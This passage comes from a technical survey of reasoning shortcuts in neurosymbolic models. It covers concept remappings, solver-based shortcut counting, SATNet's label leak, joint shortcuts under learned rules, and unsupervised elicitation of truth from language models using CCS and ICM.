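|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| The swap (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40% |
| Even digits correct, odd digits as in the swap | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0 and 1 as 5, 2 and 3 as 7, 4 as 9, 5 and 6 as 1, 7 and 8 as 3, 9 as 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Only 3, 5 and 7 used | 100% | 0% | 0.7 | 10% |

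(The reading in the fourth row is the example on the project page.)

Testing on new pairs exposes all the wrong readings, but it doesn't rank them by how many digits they get right. The swap reads no digit correctly and still gets 40% of the new sums, more than the reading with five correct digits, because its errors cancel whenever a pair has one digit below 5 and one of 5 or more. Errors on new combinations are therefore good evidence that a model misreads some digits, but the score is a poor estimate of how many. A researcher who used that score in place of concept annotations could prefer the swap to a model that reads half the digits correctly.

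*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses rsbench with a wider set of scores than earlier work, reporting concept accuracy and calibration on both familiar and new digit pairs. On the two digit datasets, its diffusion model had better concept accuracy in both settings and much better calibration than its competitors, including methods designed for shortcut awareness. On BDD-OIA, it predicted actions better than BEARS and improved on DeepProbLog's concept predictions and calibration.

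The gain in concept accuracy needs careful interpretation, because both digit datasets are built so that the labels can't determine the digits. The diffusion model's higher accuracy there must have come from a preference among equally good readings, or from the way the final digits are chosen, and that preference might not carry over to another task. Averages over a few runs are also unreliable here. On MNAdd-Half, a confident model that gets all the sums right reads either every digit correctly or, if the four pairs are equally common, half of them. If the three optimal readings were equally likely, there would be a 13% chance that none of five runs produced the correct one, and the average would then be 50% instead of the expected 67%. Reporting the runs individually would avoid this problem.

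### Counting shortcuts with a solver

The scores so far require a trained model. The countrss program in rsbench needs only the rules and the combinations in the training data, and it counts the label-preserving remappings from the parity analysis. Counting them by hand is error-prone. The *rsbench* project page lists 49 shortcuts for MNAdd-EvenOdd, which is the square of the mistaken count of seven readings per side. The correct number is 35.

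The first step is to write a remapping as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for every true concept value and a column for every predicted one. Marconato and colleagues give this table for the swapping model:

| True value | Predicts red light | Predicts no red light | Predicts pedestrian | Predicts no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
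| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a road with a pedestrian and no red light, the second and third rows give "no pedestrian" and "red light". K turns these into "stop", which is correct, and the labels for the other three combinations are also correct. A table that maps both red-light values correctly but maps both pedestrian values to "no pedestrian" fails, because a pedestrian alone would then lead to "go".

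Countrss treats each cell as a true-or-false variable and writes a logical formula over these variables. A table satisfies the formula only if it describes a proper remapping and gives the correct label for every combination in the data, so each solution is one label-preserving remapping. Computer scientists call counting these solutions *model counting*, or #SAT, where "model" means a solution of a formula, not a machine-learning model.

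The table is small because it assumes disentanglement, which lets it map each concept value separately. For 21 binary concepts, it has 42 rows and 42 columns, or 1,764 cells. A table for an unrestricted extractor would need a row and a column for every concept vector, or about 4.4 trillion cells, which is far too many for any solver.

Of the 26 deterministic shortcuts in the small driving task, only the swap fits this format. The merging model, for example, has no such table because its "red light" output depends on two true concepts at once. A count of zero therefore rules out shortcuts only for a disentangled extractor, and a network that reads a whole road scene at once usually isn't disentangled.

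Even with the smaller table, exact counting is often out of reach. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient method for that. Countrss can count exactly on small tasks and otherwise relies on ApproxMC, an approximate solver. ApproxMC adds random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to count. If 40 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960. The user chooses a tolerance and a failure probability. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true count except with that small probability. (Whether any shortcut exists is a separate question, which a solver can settle by searching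 for a second solution.)

The program can also count shortcuts when the data contain only some of the combinations, such as two of the eight vectors in three-bit parity. A team can use these counts to compare plans for a dataset before paying for it.

The count is less useful for predicting what a particular network will learn. Some Semantic Loss models avoided a shortcut in the digit addition experiment even though the count was very large. The count also gives every shortcut the same weight. One of the 26 driving shortcuts is correct except that it maps "both" to "red light only". On the invented test set, it would miss 10 of the 30 pedestrians, while the merging model misses all 30. Each still adds 1 to the count. Marconato and colleagues recommend the count as a first indication of how hard a task is, which seems reasonable.

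### Comparing several trained models

Concept annotations are often missing from the test set too. In that case, Marconato and colleagues suggest training several models to high label accuracy and checking whether they predict the same concepts. If a task has no shortcuts, every model with optimal label accuracy must predict the true concepts. So if two such models disagree on the concepts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut.

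They measure disagreement by averaging the concept predictions of $r$ models on each image and taking the entropy of the result:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\Big).$$

Suppose one model of the driving task is correct and another has learned the swap. On an empty road, or one with both a pedestrian and a red light, their predictions match and the entropy is 0. On an image with only one of the two, each model gives probability 1 to a different concept vector, so the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Half of the invented test images show only one, so the average entropy is 0.35. An engineer can use the high-entropy images to find which concepts to check, but not to determine which model is right.

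The averaged prediction of several models can have high entropy even when the models agree. If two models both give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of one half on some image, their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats, although they agree completely. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves only the part that comes from differences between them. Models can also differ because training stopped too early or because the image is unclear, so disagreement is evidence of a reasoning shortcut only when the models are well trained and the inputs are legible.

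Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut. In Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's parity experiment, 11 of 20 ordinary models learned the flipped bits. At that rate, five independently trained models would all agree about 7% of the time, and in nearly three quarters of those cases they would agree on the flipped bits. Models with the same architecture and training data may also tend toward the same wrong solution, which makes agreement more common without making the concepts any better. On MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, DeepProbLog models tended to use only three of the ten digits. Adding more models of the same kind would do little about this, but a term that rewards disagreement, as in BEARS, at least pushes later models toward a different solution.

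## When the rules are learned together with the concepts

Most of the predictors described so far use rules written by an engineer. Writing rules requires an expert, and for some tasks nobody knows the rules, so researchers have also tried to train the concept extractor and the inference layer together from labels alone.

### Visual Sudoku and a leak in the labels

An early attempt was SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and three co-authors introduced in 2019. SATNet is a neural network layer that stores logical clauses as numbers. Given the values of some true-or-false variables, it looks for values of the others that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Its approximate method lets gradients pass through, so training can adjust the clauses like any other weights.

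A Sudoku grid needs 729 such variables, one for each of nine digits in each of 81 cells. After training on 9,000 solved puzzles in symbolic form, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones without being given the rules. In the visual version, the given cells contain handwritten digits, which a convolutional network has to read first. SATNet's developers reported that it solved 63.2% of these puzzles. They put the ceiling at 74.8%, the chance that a network with 99.2% accuracy reads all the given digits correctly (36.2 on average). SATNet seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules from solved grids.

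In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, first presented in 2020) traced this result to a leak in the code. The loss compared the model's output with the solved grid in all 81 cells, including the given ones. SATNet passes the network's reading of a given cell through unchanged, so this trained the network directly on labelled digits. Leaving the given cells out of the loss fixed the leak.

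| Version | Symbolic puzzles solved | Visual puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in 2019 | 98.3% | 63.2% |
| Ten new runs, with the leak | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten new runs, without the leak | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The average of 11.9% is low because eight of the ten runs failed completely even with the leaked labels. In the two that worked, the network learned to classify digits before the layer began to solve puzzles.

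Without the leak, the network never classified digits better than chance. This failure isn't a reasoning shortcut, because the predicted labels were wrong too. Chang and colleagues also tried a much easier task, in which the network classifies a single digit and the SATNet layer only has to learn to match ten internal names to ten outputs. Some settings failed even on this task, while the best reached 99%. One requirement for success was that the network learn more slowly than the SATNet layer.

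Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the visual version with self-supervised pretraining. They report full accuracy in a setup that prevents any leak, and a further gain from a method they call proofreading. This is consistent with He and Li's later analysis, in which the network can already tell groups of images apart and training on labels is needed only to name them.

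### Two wrong parts that fit together

SATNet's failure was easy to notice because its puzzle solutions were wrong. When training succeeds, one cannot tell from the labels whether the model has learned the intended concepts and rules. Bortolotti and colleagues examine this problem in their 2025 study of identifiability.

Write β* for the true rule and β for the rule the model learns. With fixed rules, a concept remapping α had to satisfy β*(α(g)) = β*(g) on the training data. Now the condition is

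$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support},$$

and training can change both α and β to meet it.

The main example is MNIST-SumParity, where the input is two handwritten digits and the label indicates whether their sum is odd. The same network processes both images. It can output 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one, while the inference layer learns the rule "odd if the two outputs differ". For a 7 and a 4, the outputs are 1 and 0, so the model correctly predicts "odd". It is correct on all 100 pairs of digits, but the network gives the same output for a 3 and a 9, and the rule involves no addition. In one of the trained models, the part of the learned truth table in use had only the four entries for this rule.

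When the training data is incomplete, the learned rule can also give wrong labels. For example, if training leaves out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second, a rule that subtracts the second output from the first fits the training data just as well as one that compares them.

| First digit | Second digit | Correct label | Network's outputs | "Do they differ?" | Subtraction |
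|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even | odd (not in training) | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pair (α, β) that predicts the training labels optimally but doesn't have the intended meaning. The term covers models that merge digits under a correct rule, models that read every digit correctly but apply a rule that fails on new combinations, and models with both faults.

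### What counts as correct when names are arbitrary

If nobody supplies rules or concept annotations, the model has no way of knowing that we write the digit four as "4". It would be unreasonable to call it wrong for using another name consistently. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the *intended semantics* if

$$\alpha = \psi \circ P_\pi, \qquad \beta = \beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1}.$$

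Here $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one. The second equation requires the learned rule to undo both changes before applying the true rule. Such a model gives the correct label for every combination of concepts, including those missing from training.

For example, one model trained to add two digits learned the ordinary addition table, but with the digits' names changed. Its table gave 8 as the sum of "0" and "0", 6 as the sum of "1" and "1", and 7 as the sum of "0" and "1". These sums are correct because the model's "0" means 4 and its "1" means 3.

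The difference from a joint shortcut is easy to see with just the digits 0, 1 and 2 and the parity of their sum.

| True digit | Harmless renaming | Joint shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "2" | "0" |
| 1 | "0" | "1" |
| 2 | "1" | "0" |
| Learned rule | odd if exactly one output is "0" | odd if the outputs differ |

Both models label every pair correctly. An engineer can reuse the first model for addition by using one annotated image of each digit to translate its names back. No translation helps with the second model, because it gives 0 and 2 the same name.

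This standard is more lenient than the one for fixed rules. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" was a shortcut when K defined both concepts in advance. If the model learns its rule and the names are only placeholders, the swap only reorders the concepts and counts as correct. The merging model still fails, because no renaming recovers the pedestrian from an output that fires for both. But the more lenient standard assumes that somebody correctly matches the outputs to the concepts. If an engineer labels the wrong output "pedestrian" and then adds the ambulance's emergency rule, the same accident happens as before.

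### Counting pairs instead of maps

The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

$$\sum_{(\alpha, \beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G) \Big\} \;-\; C[\mathcal{G}].$$

The sum runs over all deterministic pairs of a remapping and a rule, and $C[\mathcal{G}]$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. If β is fixed to β*, only the identity remapping is correct, and the formula reduces to the earlier count, which subtracts 1.

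The three-digit parity task is small enough to count by hand. One network reads both images. The program that Bortolotti and colleagues used also allows swaps of the two predicted digits, which doubles every count.

With the true rule fixed, six maps are possible. Four keep every digit's parity, so 0 and 2 can each become 0 or 2, and 1 stays 1. The other two reverse every parity, so 0 and 2 both become 1, and 1 becomes 0 or 2. Doubling the six maps and subtracting the correct one leaves 11 shortcuts.

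When the rule is learned, all six one-to-one maps are harmless because the data determine the whole rule table under each of them. A map can't merge 1 with an even digit. If 0 and 1 had the same name, for example, the pairs (0,0) and (0,1) would give the inference layer the same input but need different labels. The remaining maps merge only 0 and 2, and there are six of them, with three choices for the shared name and two for the name of 1. Each uses only two names, so the data determine only four of the nine cells in the rule table. The other five can contain anything, so each map goes with 2⁵ = 32 rules. This gives 6 × 32 = 192 pairs, or 384 after doubling.

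| Number of digits | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| 5 | about 370 | about 116 million | about 1,400 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

(The larger numbers are estimates from an approximate solver. The paper describes its rows as covering digits from 0 to N, but the hand counts match N digits, from 0 to N − 1.)

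So most of the increase comes from cells the model never uses. Without those cells, joint shortcuts outnumber ordinary ones by 12 to 11 for three digits and by about 16 to 1 for eight. The unused cells can still matter if a person corrects a predicted concept by hand, because the corrected value may fall in a cell that training never filled.

### When labels determine both parts

The identifiability theorem for fixed rules also holds when the rules are learned, under the same three assumptions: recoverable concepts, one label per concept vector, and extremality, which penalises hedging between labels. If there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every maximum-likelihood model has the intended semantics, meaning that its concepts and rules match the intended ones up to renaming.

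If the extractor is unrestricted and there are two or more concepts, each with at least two values, the number of reasoning shortcuts is never zero. Suppose there are two binary concepts. Even if each of their four combinations had its own label, the extractor could permute the combinations in 4! = 24 ways, and a learned rule could undo any of them. Only 2! × 2! × 2! = 8 of these permutations merely reorder the two concepts or rename their values. The other 16 mix the concepts together, for example by making one output show whether the two concepts have equal values. If some combinations share a label, the extractor can also merge them.

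Joint shortcuts can disappear when one network reads each item separately, as in digit addition. If the network gave two different digits $a$ and $b$ the same name, the inference layer would receive the same input for $(a, a)$ and $(b, b)$, even though their sums are $2a$ and $2b$. The map from digits to names must therefore be one-to-one, and the data on all 100 pairs then determine the whole addition table. Two-bit parity also has no joint shortcuts under this restriction, because flipping both bits now only renames them.

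A learned layer with arbitrary weights may not satisfy extremality. Concept bottleneck models typically pass the output of their linear layer through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and never outputs exactly 1. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that such a layer satisfies extremality if its weights are large enough to make it nearly certain about the label of every concept vector.

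### Matching names before scoring

To match the learned concepts to the true ones, Bortolotti and colleagues computed the correlation between each true concept value and each predicted one on the test set. They then used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. In the addition example, this would pair the true digit 4 with the output "0".

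They computed the concept F1 after this matching. To score the rule, they translated the true concepts into the model's names, fed them to the learned inference layer and compared its outputs with the correct labels. This tests the rule separately from the extractor, so the rule can score well even if the extractor misidentifies concepts in the images.

The matching is reliable only if the model distinguishes the true concepts. Suppose a model only distinguishes even digits from odd ones and uses two of its ten names. The algorithm can match these names to one even and one odd digit, and the other eight digits get names that the model never outputs. Accuracy is then 20%. Each of the two digits matched to a used name has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.33, and the average F1 over all ten digits is 0.07. Concept collapse is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The rule score should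 be near chance, because the model never uses 96 of the 100 cells in the rule table.

### What the models learned

The experiments compared DeepProbLog, which was given the true rules, with five models that learned their own. The concept bottleneck model had no concept annotations, and for digits its inference layer assigned weights to pairs of predicted digits. *Deep Symbolic Learning* learns a truth table with fuzzy logic, and a variant of it used DeepProbLog's probabilistic reasoning instead. A version of BEARS combined one learned truth table with several extractors. A *self-explaining neural network* computes new concept weights for each input, so it has no single rule table. The next table gives F1 scores and collapse, averaged over five runs.

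| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
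| BEARS, learned rule | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

On sums, where the count of joint shortcuts is zero, several models learned both the digits and the rule almost perfectly, but no model did on parity. The parity scores of Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant match those calculated for a model that reads only parity, including the 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple solutions. A model that reads only parity needs two names and a four-cell table, which is simpler than learning ten digits and a hundred cells.

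The bottleneck model's success on sums depended on a small entropy term in its training as well as on the count. Without the term, label F1 was still 0.98, but concept F1 dropped to 0.74 and rule F1 to 0.37. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models that reach the maximum likelihood and satisfy extremality, and a softmax layer may do neither. But it means that an ordinary bottleneck model can predict labels well without learning the right concepts and rules, even when the count is zero.

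Results were similar on Clevr, a dataset of rendered scenes with two to four objects each, where the label depends on rules such as "there is a large cube and a large cylinder". The bottleneck model had a label F1 of 0.99, a concept F1 of 0.19 and a rule F1 of 0.01. The rule F1 is a strict measure because the researchers tested the rule on 100 random combinations of concepts, many of them probably unlike any scene in training.

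On the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, the bottleneck model scored 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on the rule. DeepProbLog, which was given the rules, scored 0.69 on labels and 0.44 on concepts. Neither model predicts labels well enough to meet the definition of a shortcut. The bottleneck model also barely collapsed (0.06, against 0.88 for DeepProbLog). Bortolotti and colleagues suspect this is because it was far from optimal. Both models learned concepts poorly on real images, but these results can't establish how much of the problem comes from joint shortcuts.

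### Supervising the concepts, the rule or both

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained the bottleneck model on the version of the parity task that leaves out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Besides annotating the digits, they tried *rule supervision*, which feeds true concepts directly to the inference layer and trains it to output the correct label.

| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Rule, missing pairs |
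|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Every missing pair has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01, far below chance, means the model answered "even" almost every time. Annotating all the digits raised the score to only 0.40, because the inference layer still had no examples of the missing combinations. Only both kinds of supervision together produced reliable labels, and even then the rule's score varied widely between runs (0.69 ± 0.27).

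Oddly, full rule supervision changed nothing on its own. The layer must have ended up with some other rule despite the supervision, perhaps because the label loss on real images pulled it away from the true one. The true rule treats (odd, even) and (even, odd) alike, and the same network reads both images, so a model with the true rule that got the familiar pairs right would also get the missing ones right. Bortolotti and colleagues' general explanation, that parity has shortcuts even when the rule is correct, therefore can't account for the 0.01.

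On the complete parity task, the researchers added entropy, reconstruction and contrastive terms to the bottleneck model's training and varied the share of annotated digits. More annotations improved the concepts, the rule and the collapse score. None of the three terms, alone or combined, improved the concepts or the rule at any level of annotation, and rule supervision again had little effect.

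Contrastive learning was the partial exception, because it consistently reduced collapse. But the concept score didn't rise. If each digit had received its own name, the matching step would have recovered the digits and raised the score, so the extra names probably divided the images in some other way, such as by handwriting. The pattern was similar on Clevr, where only contrastive learning was tested alongside supervision.

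This is worse than with fixed rules. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog needed only entropy and two annotated digits, because the fixed sums carried each correction over to other digits. A learned rule can adapt to a wrong digit, so correcting one concept may not correct the others.

### Consequences for concept bottleneck models

People often choose concept bottleneck models because they can see which concepts led to a decision and correct the wrong ones. The parity experiment shows that correct concepts don't guarantee a correct inference layer. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, the layer can rely on either one, whatever the true rule requires. Suppose nearly every training image with a pedestrian also has a crossing. The layer may learn to stop only for crossings, and then correcting "pedestrian" from "no" to "yes" on a road without a crossing wouldn't change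 the decision.

Many newer bottleneck models avoid manual annotation by taking concept labels from pretrained models such as CLIP. Bortolotti and colleagues advise caution because errors in those labels can themselves produce joint shortcuts. Multi-task learning narrows the possible concept extractors and rules, but if the extractor is unrestricted, even unlimited extra tasks cannot rule out any one-to-one map between concept vectors, including maps that mix concepts.

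Restricting the rule may be more promising. Bortolotti and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goyal and three co-authors, who prove that a variant of the bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels if training also favours sparse solutions. Such a preference isn't automatically safe, since the parity models failed by finding solutions that were too simple. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues still list concept-based models among the extensions and open problems, and they say that finding effective remedies that don't need extensive annotation is an open problem for the whole field.

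## Consistent reasoning over wrong concepts in large language models

The predictors discussed so far all learned from labels. Large language models may soon have to answer questions whose answers people can't check, so researchers have tried training them on consistency alone, hoping that little besides the truth is consistent enough to fit. The parallel with reasoning shortcuts has been proved exact for one such method, while for the others it rests on experiments or analogy.

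### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". A language model processes both. A *probe*, which is a small classifier, then reads the model's internal activations and gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, the method first subtracts the average activation of all "yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "no" statements. The loss for one question is

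$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term rewards confidence.

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | yes |
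| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | undecided |

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model are likely to be this consistent. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When a misleading prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS stayed above 80%, which suggested that it was detecting something other than the model's upcoming output.

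### Parity with only one label

CCS is a version of the two-bit parity task. The concepts are "the first statement is true" and "the second statement is true", and K is the rule that exactly one of them holds. Every question therefore has the label "odd". The Semantic Loss for this rule would be

$$-\ln\big[p^+(1-p^-) + (1-p^+)\,p^-\big],$$

which is zero only at (1,0) and (0,1), exactly where the CCS loss is zero. The two losses differ elsewhere, but they have the same optima.

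If the probe's output depended only on whether each statement is true, this would be the parity task with one shared map, because the probe applies the same function to both statements. For two bits, that task has two solutions, the correct one and the one that flips both bits. CCS has the same ambiguity, since its loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options on the test set and reported the better one, which uses a little information from the labels. They also describe how conjunctions could resolve the ambiguity without labels. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Flipping all three makes A false and "A and B" true, which is impossible.

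Real activations contain much more than truth, so the loss has many more solutions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can minimise the loss, even one unrelated to truth. Let $h(q)$ be such a feature, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, and set $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The first term becomes $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because either $h$ or $1 - h$ is 0.

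With $N$ questions, there are $2^N$ ways to assign a yes or no to each, and all of them are optimal. Burns and colleagues typically trained on 600 questions per dataset, for which this number has 181 digits. The same task has just four deterministic concept remappings, since (1,0) and (0,1) can each go to either vector. A remapping only records what happens to each true vector on average. A probe that follows the number of letters is certain about every question but gives each true vector a mixture of readings.

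Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem, using a corrected version of the loss, for probes that are not fully confident. For any such probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss. The table shows a simple example with the original loss, where exchanging $p^+$ and $p^-$ reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.05.

Neither theorem shows that training will find a wrong probe, or even that a linear probe can represent every set of answers. In fact, a linear probe can't answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything once the averages are subtracted, because its average raw score is then the same for the "yes" statements as for the "no" statements. The score therefore can't be positive on all of one kind and negative on all of the other. Like the entropy term for digits, the subtraction prevents one kind of collapse without favouring the truth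 among the remaining answers.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what probes learn in practice. They took film reviews to be classified as positive or negative and appended either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to each prompt. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, CCS classified the original reviews well, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to chance when the words were added. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting point, perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

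Real data do not look like this, so the next experiment inserted a character's opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a third test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give her opinion of the final text, but when that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. They were still fairly accurate on other topics, so this was not a general loss of accuracy.

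Two simpler methods that ignore the negation rule also followed the random words and Alice's stated opinion. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and the other sorted the activations into two clusters. Both were less sensitive to the anti-capitalist Alice. PCA and CCS agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. So the negation rule probably had little effect, and the probes found whichever feature stood out most in the activations. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all these settings, so the activations contained the right information.

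The probe had not learned sentiment, but it is less certain that it had learned Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

These experiments are dated, as they used models from 2022 and earlier. Later work has mostly tried to prevent the probe from picking up the wrong features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the activation pairs and subtracting a separate average within each cluster. If the clusters correspond to "banana" and "shed", this removes the distraction, but the next most prominent feature may still not be the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests whether probes can find the truth when a model's overt answers are unreliable.

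### Labels that predict each other

A more ambitious method replaces the probe with the language model's own judgement of which labels belong together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for true-or-false labels that maximise

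$$U(D) = w \sum_{i} \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D).$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. For each claim $x_i$, the prompt contains all the other claims with their labels as examples, and the score is the log-probability that the language model assigns to the label $y_i$. $I(D)$ counts *logical inconsistencies*, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. The weight $w$ starts at 50.

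The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time so that the search accepts fewer such changes. On average, each label takes two to four steps. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

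The separate repair step is needed because the score does little to enforce logical consistency. Lowering one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the score by 50 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.5), or about 29 points, whereas a contradictory pair reduces it by only 2, one for each order in which the formula counts the pair.

One of the paper's examples shows that the extra information comes from pretraining. Four claims compare lying with honesty, and cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Each comparison appears in both directions, and each claim asserts that one option is "more harmless" than the other. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two are mixed, for instance rating honesty as more harmless than lying but cheating as more harmless than correct code, and one label would be hard for a model to predict from the others. The other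 two are coherent, with one rating honesty and correct code as more harmless and the other rating lying and cheating as more harmless. K cannot distinguish between these two, so the choice depends only on the grasp of "harmless" that the model acquired in pretraining.

The next table compares the methods' accuracy in percent. The methods used Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others.

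| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on correct labels | Trained on ordinary human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 | – |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | – | 65.5 |

ICM almost matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced ones. It was also 79.7% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately, so the method does not simply keep the coherent labelling closest to where it starts.

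Wen and colleagues also used a faster variant to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, a reward model learned from those labels, and the assistant trained against the reward model. It scored about the same as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. (The judge was another of Anthropic's reward models, so this is not a fully independent check.)

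In an experiment designed to make ICM fail, the model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. As in the digit example, the instruction and the consistency rule allowed several interpretations. Pretraining did not favour the intended one.

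### When another concept is just as coherent

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It excludes most of the $2^N$ sets of answers, because random labels can't be predicted from each other. But labels that record the political leaning of a set of statements, or Alice's opinions, are also mutually predictable.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in Llama 3.1 models. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. It labels the data over several rounds, using each round's labels as examples in the next. They also tested CCS, PCA and probes trained on easy questions with known answers.

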